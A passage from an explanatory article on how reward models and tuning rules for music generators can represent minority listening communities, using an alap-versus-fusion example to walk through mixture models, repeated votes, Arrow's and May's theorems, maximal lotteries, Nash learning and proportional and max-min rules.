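loss = −log S(r_g(winner) − r_g(loser)).

Each community then has its own ranking, as in the three-clip example. But a small community's votes alone may be too few to train a good model.

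A shared score with a correction avoids this:

r(x, g) = b(x) + d_g(x).

Everyone's votes determine b, and the community's votes determine d_g. The developer minimises the usual loss plus a penalty on large corrections, so d_g stays near zero unless the votes support a larger correction. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) applies the same idea to individual annotators, with a consensus ranking and personal deviations from it. It also models position bias, so that a listener who habitually clicks the second clip isn't mistaken for someone with unusual taste.

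The correction has to depend on both the clip and the community. A fixed bonus for each community would raise both clips' scores equally and cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other, as the deduction for machine origin did with the reels. If a developer added a community label to TuneJury's 2,048 input numbers, the hidden layers would have to combine the label with the sound.

Separate scores can be worth fitting even if the developer wants a single generator. Shirali and colleagues studied methods that tune a generator directly on votes to maximise the average reward across types of user. They proved that with more than three types, any such method that reliably finds the best generator must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Fitting a score for each type and then averaging the scores uses all the votes. They also tested a reward model on chatbot replies,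 with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. The model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs when trained on pooled votes, and on 93.9% when trained only on labels that all three types agreed on.

Group labels can also help at the tuning stage. Suppose majority listeners give a generator's outputs an average reward of 0.8 and minority listeners give theirs 0.3. An output that earns 0.4 from a minority listener is better than usual for that group. If training compares it with a batch average of 0.7, however, the generator learns to avoid it. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, instead measure each reward against the group's own history:

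advantage = (reward − group's past average) / group's past standard deviation.

They tested this by sorting users into clusters by their profiles and having language models pick a user's next film from four candidates. Accuracy rose from 63.79% to 65.77%. Another test used music listening histories, but the model read and wrote text descriptions of tracks, with no audio.

### How a small community's preference becomes a tie

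The penalty on corrections protects a small community's score from noise, but it also pulls that score towards everyone else's. In the earlier example of the idiomatic clip A and the fusion clip B, the pooled gap, r_A − r_B, is −1.39, which means that 80% of voters choose B. In one community, 20 of 25 voters choose A, so their own gap is +1.39.

Call the community's fitted gap t. Near its lowest point, the logistic loss from n votes is roughly a parabola, ½ n p(1 − p)(t − 1.39)², where p is the community's 80% share for A. With 25 votes, n p(1 − p) is 25 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 4. Let the penalty be ½ λ(t + 1.39)² with λ = 4, and treat the pooled gap as fixed. The sum is lowest at

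t = (4 × 1.39 − 4 × 1.39) / (4 + 4) = 0.

The community's preference has turned into a tie. If 2,500 members vote in the same proportions, the first 4 becomes 400:

t = (400 × 1.39 − 4 × 1.39) / (400 + 4) = 1.36.

The larger community keeps almost all of its preference.

The parabola is only a rough approximation with so few votes. With the exact logistic loss, 25 votes leave a gap of 0.19, which predicts that 55% of the community would choose A, still far below the 80% who did. The 20 votes out of 25 are good evidence of a real preference, since people choosing at random would favour A that strongly only about once in 500 tries.

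The problem is that λ = 4 suits communities whose gaps typically fall within about 0.5 of the pooled gap, and this community's gap is 2.77 away. A developer with data on many communities could estimate the typical distance instead. If it were 2.77, λ would be about 0.13, and the estimated gap for the 25 voters would be 1.30. But if 19 other communities voted exactly like the pool and only this one differed, the typical distance would be 0.62, λ would be 2.6 and the community's estimated gap would be 0.29. A tradition that disagrees with everyone else is therefore the hardest for this method to represent, and it needs more votes than a community with ordinary tastes.

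### What two votes from one listener reveal

Even if nobody recorded the voters' communities, linking each person's votes can reveal groups, as it did with the split and hesitant audiences. Asking voters about the same pair twice also measures how much of the disagreement is stable.

Suppose half of one audience always chooses clip A and the other half always chooses clip B, while everyone in a second audience flips a coin. With one vote per person, both audiences split about 50 to 50. A second vote distinguishes them, because everyone in the first audience repeats their choice, while the coin-flippers repeat theirs only about half the time.

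Saravanan and colleagues prove the general result. Count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. Persistent disagreement, τ, is how much listeners' average votes vary from person to person, and

τ = average of (first vote × second vote) − (average vote)².

For the firm camps τ is 1 − 0 = 1, and for the coin-flippers it is 0 − 0 = 0. An equivalent form of the theorem is easier to use with ordinary agreement figures: τ/2 is how often two different people disagree minus how often one person disagrees with themselves. This is 50% − 0% = 50% for the camps and 50% − 50% = 0% for the coin-flippers.

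The theorem assumes that a listener's second vote doesn't depend on the first. If people remember what they chose and repeat it to seem consistent, listeners who first chose at random will look like groups with firm, opposing preferences. Flexer and colleagues waited two weeks between tests of song similarity, which reduces this risk.

Repeated votes don't show whether a listener who chooses at random likes both clips equally or would reject both. Saravanan and colleagues show that an option to decline lets a developer estimate the share of listeners without a preference, and that both repeated votes and this option are needed to describe listeners' preferences fully. By their formulas, a developer who wants to be 95% sure of classifying one pair of clips correctly needs about 15,300 single votes, 3,800 repeated pairs of votes and 240 votes with the option to decline, if the pair's true values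 are at least 0.2 from the cut-offs. In their tests, which used only simulated listeners, 512 single votes and at most 64 of each other kind were enough.

Shirali and colleagues' version of the result also covers the case where one person votes on two different pairs. A developer needs both votes to tell a shared standard from individual taste. The researchers train a model to predict how often the same person makes both of two given choices.

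#### How strongly a listener prefers a clip

More repeated votes from each listener can also show how strongly that listener prefers a clip. Suppose 80% of listeners prefer the fusion clip by one point and the other 20% prefer the idiomatic clip by five. The idiomatic clip is ahead by 0.2 points on average. But if each person votes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, it wins only 41% of the votes, and collecting single votes from more people won't change that. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many votes each person must cast on the same pair before a developer can rank items by average benefit.

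The assumption is that a listener who prefers a clip by one point will choose it about 73% of the time, and one who prefers it by five points will choose it 99% of the time. The obvious estimate of the size of a preference is the logarithm of wins over losses, but this is infinite if the listener always chooses the same clip. One of Aiyer and Shao's methods replaces it with H(wins) − H(losses), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. Choosing A four times out of five gives 1.08, and choosing it every time gives 2.28. The bias in these estimates shrinks exponentially as the number of repeats grows, so the repeats needed rise only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average benefit that the ranking must detect, and no method can do better.

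Even a few repeats ask a lot of listeners. Comparing two one-minute clips five times takes ten minutes, and Aiyer and Shao note that an early Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The method also treats a consistent preference as a strong one. A sitar player might reject the wrong raga every time without minding it much, and the formula would produce a very strong preference.

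### Finding groups from linked votes

A mixture model assumes that listeners belong to one of K groups, each with its own score. If π_k is the share of listeners in group k, one listener's votes add

loss = −log Σ_k π_k × Π S(r_k(winner) − r_k(loser)),

where the product runs over all of that listener's votes. A group therefore has to account for a person's votes together. Training produces K scores for each clip, the size of each group and, for anyone who has voted, the probability that they belong to each group.

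Suppose 20% of listeners are insiders, who choose the idiomatic clip in 80% of comparisons, and the rest choose it in 20%. After one vote for an idiomatic clip, the chance that the voter is an insider is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%.

After two such votes it is 80%, and after three it is 94%. Music Arena's early visitors cast about three votes each, which would be enough if every vote were about an alap. If only one prompt in twenty asks for traditional music, an average of only 0.15 of each visitor's three votes would help.

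The groups are also unlabelled. One might consist of people who know Hindustani music, and another of people listening on phone speakers. To identify them, the developer has to examine which clips each group favours, preferably with help from someone who knows the tradition.

#### Blends of shared scores

Instead of placing each listener in one group, a model can blend several scores. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a model with K shared reward functions V_k, in which listener n's score is

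r_n(x) = Σ_k w_nk V_k(x).

Each listener's weights w_nk are non-negative and add up to 1. Training fits the functions and the weights together by minimising the logistic loss. Someone who plays the sitar and loves film songs can have large weights on two functions. For a new listener, the model has to estimate only K − 1 numbers, so a few votes may be enough.

These models can still fail to represent a minority. If all K functions score the fusion clip above the idiomatic one, every weighted average of them does too, so no choice of weights can represent the insiders. Training will fit one of the functions to the insiders' standard only if that lowers the total loss enough, which again depends on how many votes they cast.

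*Preference Completion* (2015) estimates that if listeners' tastes combine r underlying patterns, each listener must make about r(1 + items/listeners) comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For Music Arena's early visitors and the roughly 2,100 clips they compared, the formula gives about 7 comparisons per person for one pattern and 33 for five, well above the three or so they made. A reward model can work with fewer comparisons because it learns about sounds that many clips share, whereas the formula treats every item as unrelated.

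With so few votes, it helps to know how uncertain a listener's weights are. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) estimates a bell curve for the listener's taste from each past vote and multiplies the curves together. Votes that give more information about the listener have narrower curves and count for more.

#### A latent vector

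Variational preference learning, which dates from 2024, drops the fixed list of functions. One network, the encoder, reads a listener's past votes and produces a probability distribution over a vector z, a short list of numbers that summarises the listener's taste. A second network, the decoder, scores a clip given z. Training maximises

average of log P(listener's votes | z) − β × (distance of the z distribution from a standard one).

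The second term discourages the model from treating every listener as an exception. Much like the shrinkage penalty, it keeps a listener with few votes close to the standard distribution.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the decoder can learn to ignore z, so the model goes back to producing a single pooled score. On a simple text dataset about pets, the encoder clearly separated two simulated types of user. On a harder dataset, with two or four simulated types who valued qualities such as honesty or helpfulness, all the users merged into one cluster.

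Kim and Kim also devised a test of whether the encoder has learned anything about a user. They reverse every vote the user cast, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite taste, and run the encoder again. If the user's vector, z, is almost unchanged, the encoder has learned nothing about the user. On the pets data, Llama 3.1 8B failed this test and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B passed. Kim and Kim suggest that a strong decoder can predict many votes from the text alone and so makes little use of z. To fix this, they train the encoder to give opposite users opposite vectors, and they report less collapse and better predictions. A developer of a music model could run the same test on a sitar player's votes before claiming that the model represents that player's taste.

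### A range of scores when nobody recorded the voters

Distributional preference learning works with completely anonymous votes. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, each clip gets a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the model predicts

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed vote. A second version gives each clip a probability for each of several fixed score values.

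They tested both versions on the chatbot votes about helpfulness and harmlessness described earlier. Their measure, r², is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from hidden context. With the first version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but only 0.53 for the two sets of votes combined. The second version showed the same drop. The drop showed that something was missing from the data, even though the model had no information about which question each rater answered. A similar drop after merging two sets of music votes would be a sign to a developer that the voters had used different standards.

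But a spread shows only that listeners disagree and doesn't identify who disagrees. Suppose each listener rates each clip "high" or "low", and 20% rate the idiomatic clip high while 80% rate the fusion clip high. The listeners might form two camps that each rate one clip high and the other low, in which case the idiomatic clip wins 20% of the votes. Or opinions of the two clips might be unrelated. Then 4% of listeners prefer the idiomatic clip and 32% rate the clips equally. If that 32% pick at random, the idiomatic clip again wins 20%. The model's output is the same for both audiences, and it offers no way to give a particular listener the clip they would like.

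The size of the spread can also be arbitrary, because doubling every μ and every σ leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse labels such as good, normal and bad, which act as fixed points on the scale. The yes-or-no verdicts from Sturm's judges could serve the same purpose for music.

Siththaranjan and colleagues used the spread to make a chatbot safer by scoring each reply near the bottom of its range instead of at its mean. With the second version, this cut the share of trick prompts on which the harmful reply scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The figures for an ordinary pooled model were 25.1% and 68.2%, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring and not from the spread alone. Caution makes sense when one of the two standards concerns harm,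 but in music it would favour a compromise clip that everybody finds tolerable over the idiomatic and fusion clips, because each of those scores low with some listeners.

### Who draws the groups

A listener's country is the easiest label to collect. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) asked 361 people in Japan, Argentina and Italy to rate how sweet, sour, bitter or salty AI-generated clips sounded, along with their emotion and warmth. Agreement on the four tastes, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.172 within Japan, 0.192 within Argentina and 0.103 within Italy.

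Much of the apparent difference between countries came from how people used the scale. Japanese participants gave an average rating of 2.69 out of 5, compared with just under 2 in the other countries. This overall difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for each person's rating habits. Italian and Japanese listeners still tended to call harsh clips sour, while Argentine listeners called them bitter. However, each pattern involving country accounted for less than 3% of the variation.

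Judging how salty music sounds is an unusual task, and listeners heard only 39 of the 100 clips as the taste the prompt asked for. Irish musicians judging a reel would presumably agree more. Still, the results are consistent with *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026), which reports that annotators' backgrounds helped models predict which texts a group would find offensive more than which texts an individual would. A country label might therefore make a score more accurate for the average Italian listener but do little for a sitar player in Rome.

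Data that record people's backgrounds are also useful for checking a pooled model. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared text reward models with the opinions of demographic groups in PRISM, one such dataset. The match with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 depending on the model, and the choice of model affected the match more than the choice of group. But the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was similar for every model. A better reward model could therefore improve results for everyone while the same groups remained the worst served.

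#### Too few groups or too many

Any group can contain a minority, such as a smaller gharana within Hindustani music, and training can erase that minority's preferences from the model. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) studies language models tuned to match the opinions of demographic groups. Its training pairs mark each group's most common answer as preferred and every other answer as rejected, even one that a large minority of the group chose. Its categories are also coarse, with divorced, separated and widowed people in one group.

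Dividing listeners into smaller groups leaves each group short of votes again. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also describes this trade-off. If the community with 2,500 votes were split into 100 groups of 25, the penalty used above would pull each group's score to a tie. A developer can avoid this by pulling each small group's score towards its parent community's instead of towards the whole audience's. A gharana with 25 votes would then start from the Hindustani score of +1.36, and its votes would be needed only to estimate how far it differs from that score.

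However listeners are grouped, a developer should check that the group labels help predict votes. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* mentions randomly assigned groups as a comparison. If scores fitted to random groups predict votes as well as scores fitted to communities, the community labels don't improve the predictions.

#### Asking listeners to choose a community

Listeners could state which traditions they know, which is probably the best label for most purposes but is easy to fake. Suppose 200 insiders and 5,000 other people vote. If 4% of the others tick "Hindustani music", they make up half of the labelled group. If every real insider then picks the idiomatic clip and every false one picks the fusion clip, the group's score is a tie. People also have more reason to claim a label when it gives them more influence. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*,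 list strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems of systems that learn from many people's preferences. A short listening test, such as picking out which of three recordings is in a named raga, would stop most casual impostors, but it would also exclude some devoted listeners who never learned the names.

Listeners who answer honestly also risk their privacy. A musical tradition can hint at someone's religion or ethnicity, and a community with a dozen voters offers little anonymity, especially if the record also includes a coded internet address. One option is federated training, which keeps votes on each listener's device and sends out only model updates. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) combines this with a latent vector for each user. Keeping votes on the device protects listeners, but outsiders then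 have a harder time checking whether a group's score reflects its votes.

### Music systems that model one listener

Modelling each person separately avoids having to define groups, and music researchers have done this more than they have modelled communities. The survey *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025) describes generators that infer a user's taste from listening histories and ratings, and one that refines its music as the user responds.

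*PAG-Agent* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that comes closest to using a listener's community. The researchers recruited 100 people from several countries, each of whom supplied ten favourite songs and a profile that included age, occupation, personality type and cultural background. A language model that accepts audio turned the songs and profile into a written summary of the person's taste, and another language model turned the summary into instructions for a music generator. Fifty participants later rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing that the music had been tailored to them.

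| Instructions based on | Musicality | Personal preference |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the listener | 4.30 | 3.68 |
| Songs and profile, without a summary | 4.42 | 4.12 |
| Songs and profile, through a summary | 4.40 | 4.76 |

People liked the tailored music more but considered all three kinds about equally well made, so a score for general quality would have missed most of the difference. Whether cultural background contributed is less clear. When Mao and colleagues removed the profile, their automatic measure of fit fell from 0.74 to 0.60. But that measure compares the music with a reference drawn from the same songs and profile, so including the profile could raise the score even if listeners noticed no difference. The researchers also didn't test cultural background separately from age or occupation. PAG-Agent doesn't learn from votes. Its researchers are withholding the raw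 data so that nobody can re-identify the participants.

*Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences* (Hidaka, Imasato and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for learning a person's taste from rankings alone. In each round, a language model wrote three short pieces in notation, a rater ranked them against the best piece so far, and the model revised its guess about what the rater valued. The 16 raters were formulas, each with a hidden target such as a slow tempo or a rising melody. Over 480 runs of 20 rounds, the system closed 52% of the distance to the target on average. Writing 60 varied pieces without feedback and keeping the best closed 62%. The system's written guesses predicted preferences between new pieces little better than chance.

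Feedback helped with two targets that were hard to hit by chance, but the system generally did worse the further a target was from what the language model tended to write unprompted. A listener's preference for alaps is a distant target in this sense if the generator rarely produces anything like an alap.

Liessens Dujardin and Miao (2026), in *MusicTwins*, go further and train a model to answer questions about recordings as a particular person would. They used writings by 85 Reddit users, and a language model compiled each user's country, education, personality and musical background from them. The trained model can answer questions such as which of two interpretations the person would prefer, so in principle it could vote on that person's behalf. Training made it better at imitating ten people who were not in the training data, though another language model did most of the judging.

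Liessens Dujardin and Miao mention reward models as a possible use, but they matched the writings to a catalogue of classical recordings and did not test the model on a community's votes. A simulated insider built this way would be limited to the information about ragas in its audio model and in the writings of the person it simulates. Simulated votes would also make a small community look larger in the data without adding any judgements from its members.

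## What voting theory allows when one output must serve several communities

Even if a developer knows exactly what each community prefers, giving everyone who requests an alap the same clip will give some listeners the wrong one. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of elections and other group decisions, deals with this kind of problem. An and Du point out that machine-learning systems often apply a voting rule that nobody has examined, as when a pooled score ranks clips by their Borda scores.

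An example with two clips is enough to compare the options. In it, 80% of listeners prefer a fusion clip, and the 20% who know the tradition prefer an idiomatic one. Unless stated otherwise, both communities care equally about the choice, and the untuned generator produces each clip half the time.

### Two clips: May's theorem

In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way to choose between two options that meets three conditions:

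- **Equal voters.** Exchanging two people's votes doesn't change the result.
- **Equal options.** If everyone switches their vote, the result switches too.
- **Responsiveness.** If the options are tied and one voter moves to an option, that option wins. Further support can't make it lose.

The proof starts with an even split. If everyone switches their vote, the totals don't change, so a rule that counts voters equally must give the same result. But a rule that treats the options equally must reverse the result, and only a tie stays the same when reversed. One extra vote then breaks the tie, and more votes for that side can't undo this, so the fusion clip wins at 80 to 20.

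A developer who wants to rank the idiomatic clip first has to give up one of the conditions, most obviously the equal treatment of voters. Counting a sitar player's vote more than anyone else's is hard to justify when the question is which clip people enjoy. But many of the 80% can't tell whether a clip is an alap. The theorem doesn't specify who should vote, so for that question a developer could ask only people who know the form and apply majority rule among them.

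May's theorem also covers only rules that result in a winner or a tie. It therefore doesn't cover a generator that plays the fusion clip four times in five and the idiomatic clip the rest of the time.

### Three or more clips: Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, first published in 1950, concerns rules that combine each voter's ranking of three or more options into one ranking for the group. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

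- **Any rankings.** The rule works whatever rankings people submit, and its own ranking is consistent. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's order of two options depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- **No dictator.** There is no single voter whose strict preferences always become the group's.

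The Borda count violates independence. With the 55/45 audience described earlier, adding a clip that couldn't win changed which of the other two came first. The Bradley-Terry fit also violates independence, and Ge and colleagues showed that a reward model that adds up features can violate unanimity as well.

Majority voting on each pair satisfies independence and unanimity, but it may not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three communities of equal size rank three clips from best to worst, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

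Neither theorem, Arrow's included, implies that pooling must erase minorities. The votes of the 20% remain in the data whatever rule the developer applies. The theorems also allow a developer to give each community its own ranking, choose clips partly by chance, or collect ratings that show how much people care.

Meeting Arrow's conditions wouldn't protect a minority anyway. With only two clips, majority rule meets them all, and the idiomatic clip still loses.

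### How strongly to tune

Generators usually choose by chance, and tuning changes the odds. In the standard method, the developer maximises

average score − (1/β) × distance from the untuned generator.

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a set of probabilities has moved from another. A larger β makes the distance matter less. The best solution, or policy, is the tuning formula from the three-clip example:

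tuned chance of a clip ∝ untuned chance × exp(β × score).

Moving a little probability from the idiomatic clip to the fusion clip raises the average score in proportion to the gap between their scores. It also increases the distance in proportion to the logarithm of the factor by which tuning has already multiplied the fusion clip's odds. At the best solution, the gain in score equals the penalty for the added distance, which happens when that factor is exp(β × gap).

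The 80/20 vote gives a reward gap of ln 4, so tuning multiplies the fusion clip's odds by 4 to the power of β. With the same reward model, the odds are 4 to 1 at β = 1, and the idiomatic clip appears 20% of the time. It appears 6% of the time at β = 2 and about 0.1% of the time at β = 5, where the odds are 1,024 to 1.

At β = 1, a 20% minority gets 20% of the output only if the clips start out equally likely. If the untuned generator made the idiomatic clip only 1% of the time, the same tuning would reduce it to 0.25%. Strong tuning also magnifies narrow majorities. With a 51/49 split and β = 50, the losing clip appears 12% of the time. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing of a generator's output preference collapse, and mention methods that counter it by limiting how strongly training optimizes a single score.

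### One split under several rules

The table applies different rules to the same 80/20 split. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen listener gets the clip they prefer.

| Rule | Idiomatic clip appears | Listeners who get their preferred clip |
|---|---|---|
| Always return the highest-scoring clip | 0% | 80% |
| Tune at β = 1 | 20% | 68% |
| Tune at β = 5 | About 0.1% | About 80% |
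| Maximal lottery, or Nash learning with no distance penalty | 0% | 80% |
| Pick a random listener and return their favourite | 20% | 68% |
| Max-min: make the worse-off community as well off as possible | 50% | 50% |
| Give each community its own clip | Always for insiders, never for others | 100% |

Always returning the fusion clip satisfies 80% of listeners, while playing the two clips in proportion to the vote satisfies only 68%. The proportional rule matches a fusion listener with the fusion clip 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and an insider with the idiomatic clip 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). When the same probabilities apply to everyone, raising the minority's chance of hearing its preferred clip lowers the majority's.

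### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A lottery, in this literature, is a set of probabilities for the options. Two lotteries can compete by each drawing a clip and letting listeners vote between the two. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats on average. Formally, let M(x, y) be the share of listeners who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. Then p is maximal if, for every lottery q,

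average of M(x, y) ≥ 0, with x drawn from p and y from q.

If one clip beats every other clip by a majority, making it the Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always returns it. When majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery mixes clips, so in the example with three equal communities each clip appears a third of the time.

Maximal lotteries don't give communities proportional representation. Suppose 40% of listeners rank the clips A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A and 25% rank them C, A, B. The maximal lottery plays A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The smallest community hears its favourite more often than the middle-sized one does, because the probabilities depend on the margins in pairwise comparisons and not on how many people rank each clip first.

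In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should replace the usual pooled score with maximal lotteries. They cite a proof that this is the only chance-based rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's main conditions. Adding exact copies of a clip doesn't change the result, but Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

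Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea to a whole generator. Instead of giving each clip a score, the developer trains a model to predict which of two clips listeners would prefer. The generator then competes against versions of itself, and training looks for the policy

π* = the π that maximises the smallest value of P(π beats π′) over all rivals π′.

No rival generator would win more than half the votes against the solution. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution approximates a maximal lottery. They report that in controlled experiments it followed majority preferences and handled cycles better than standard tuning.

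On the 80/20 split, Nash learning always returns the fusion clip. With the 55/45 audience, it is worse for the minority than the pooled score, which ranked the idiomatic clip first, because Nash learning returns the majority's favourite and 45% of listeners don't get the clip they wanted.

In practice, developers also penalise distance from the untuned generator here, and Halpern and colleagues give a version with this penalty. With two clips, it works like ordinary tuning, except that the gap between them is 0.3 instead of ln 4, because it is measured as the fusion clip's lead over an even split. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the odds in favour of the fusion clip are exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20 to 1, and the idiomatic clip makes up about 5% of the output.

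### What votes hide

The argument for Nash learning rests on how much listeners benefit on average, which can be only partly inferred from votes. Suppose each listener values each clip between 0 and 1 and votes according to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the log-odds of choosing one clip over another are η times the difference in their values. With a larger η, listeners more reliably choose the clip they value more. At η = 5, a listener who values one clip at 0 chooses the other 92% of the time if they value it at 0.5, and 99% of the time if they value it at 1. Doubling the strength of the preference therefore raises the clip's share of the votes by only 7 percentage points.

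In the earlier example, the majority preferred the fusion clip by one point and insiders preferred the idiomatic clip by five. The idiomatic clip had the higher average but lost the vote, so Nash learning would always return the fusion clip. At η = 5, those preferences mean that the fusion clip is worth 0.2 to the majority, the idiomatic clip is worth 1 to insiders, and the other clip is worth nothing to each group. The best possible average value is then 1.25 times the average that listeners get, a ratio that social choice theorists call distortion.

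How bad can this ratio become? In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove that with one vote per listener and enough clips, no rule can guarantee a ratio below

D = (η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η)).

For hesitant voters with η = 1, D is 1.08. At η = 5 it is 2.53, and for larger η it is roughly η/2.

The proof uses audiences whose votes carry no information about which clip has the highest average value. In one such audience, 20% of listeners value the idiomatic clip at 1 and every other clip at 0, while the remaining 80% value the idiomatic clip at 0 and every other clip at 0.10. At η = 5, the minority's near-certain votes balance the majority's faint preferences, so every pair of clips splits 50 to 50. The idiomatic clip has an average value of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but the votes don't distinguish it from them. With many clips,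 a rule therefore has little chance of picking it.

Under Nash learning, the ratio never exceeds D, which is the best possible worst case under these assumptions. If the developer always returns the clip with the highest pooled score, the ratio can approach η for decisive voters. Gölz and colleagues guarantee only that it stays below D², which is 6.4 at η = 5.

This guarantee does not protect the minority in the original 80/20 split. When both communities care equally, always returning the fusion clip gives the highest possible average, 0.8. Nash learning therefore achieves a distortion of 1, the best possible, while the insiders get nothing. The guarantee also weakens as voters become more decisive. For insiders who reject a wrong raga every time, η is effectively infinite and there is no bound.

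#### When tuning has to stay close to the original

The pooled score does much worse when a developer can move the generator only a limited distance. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with η, and their construction can be adapted to music. Suppose most votes compare clips with a popular track that the generator hardly ever makes, and the generator mainly makes two other clips. The first has modest value for nearly everyone but loses to the popular track almost every time. The second is worthless to nearly everyone, but a tiny group loves it and votes for it over the popular track, so it wins slightly more often than the first. The pooled score therefore ranks the second clip higher, and tuning shifts almost all the output to it.

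In this example, the pooled score favours a tiny minority at the majority's expense, so its errors don't always favour the larger group. Nash learning avoids this because the rivals it competes against are under the same distance limit. They can't rely on the popular track either, so each of the two clips has to do well against the other.

### Proportional rules

The simplest way to give each community a share of the output is to pick a listener at random for each request and return their favourite clip, which voting theorists call random dictatorship. It gives a 20% minority 20% of the output, however many clips there are. An insider who requests ten clips has an 89% chance of getting at least one idiomatic one.

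The rule requires each listener's favourite clip, which pairwise votes may not reveal. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from TuneJury's) instead uses each clip's worst result against any other clip. If a clip won only 20% of the votes there, it can't be the favourite of more than 20% of listeners, because everyone who liked it best would have voted for it. The rule then plays each clip in proportion to this upper limit.

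With two clips, that gives exactly 80% and 20%. In the earlier example with a compromise clip, the limits are 0.8 for the fusion clip and 0.2 for each of the others. They add up to 1.2, so each is divided by 1.2, and the fusion clip appears 67% of the time and the idiomatic and compromise clips 17% each. The idiomatic clip gets slightly less than its 20% share because some of the output goes to the compromise clip, which is nobody's favourite.

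Kim, Zhang and colleagues also limit how much a group can gain by voting dishonestly. In this example, insiders could pretend to like the compromise clip least. That clip's limit would drop to zero and the idiomatic clip would rise from 17% to 20%, but insiders couldn't push the idiomatic clip any higher.

Near-copies are a bigger problem. If the candidates are the idiomatic clip and nine versions of the fusion clip, and listeners split evenly between the versions, each version has a limit of 0.5. The idiomatic clip then appears only 4% of the time, while random dictatorship would return it 20% of the time.

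No rule can guarantee every community a share and also return a Condorcet winner every time. The 80/20 split shows this because the fusion clip is the Condorcet winner and would take all the output. Kim, Zhang and colleagues therefore add a setting that moves gradually from proportional output to always returning the clip with the highest limit. They point out that proportional output is also more stable. When listeners split 51 to 49, both the highest-score rule and Nash learning return only the majority's clip, so if two listeners in a hundred change sides, all the output switches to the other clip.

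They tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The table shows how often each method's recommendation would beat a randomly chosen film, and the smallest fraction of its proportional share that any film received.

| Method | Wins against a random film | Smallest fraction of a proportional share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pooled score | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional rule | 59.9% | 0.49 |

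The proportional rule gave every film at least about half the exposure its number of fans would justify, but the win rate fell by 18 percentage points. A test with a language model and simulated preferences about colours showed a similar trade-off. The trade-off was smaller and less consistent with simulated preferences about expertise and writing style. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to another language model's errors in classifying the responses.

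### Max-min alignment

A proportional rule gives a 2% community 2% of the output, which may be too little to matter. Max-min alignment ignores the size of each community. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first sort voters into groups and fit a score for each group, as in the mixture models described earlier. At each step of tuning, they find the group with the lowest average score and adjust the generator to raise it.

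With equal stakes, let p be the probability of choosing the idiomatic clip. Insiders get an average benefit of p, and everyone else gets 1 − p. The smaller of these two benefits is largest when p = 50%.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on generated film reviews. In the simulated votes, 80% of voters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard tuning made the reviews positive but long, while max-min made them positive and short. This is a favourable case because the two preferences are compatible, whereas a clip can't be both the glossy fusion piece that most listeners want and the alap that insiders want.

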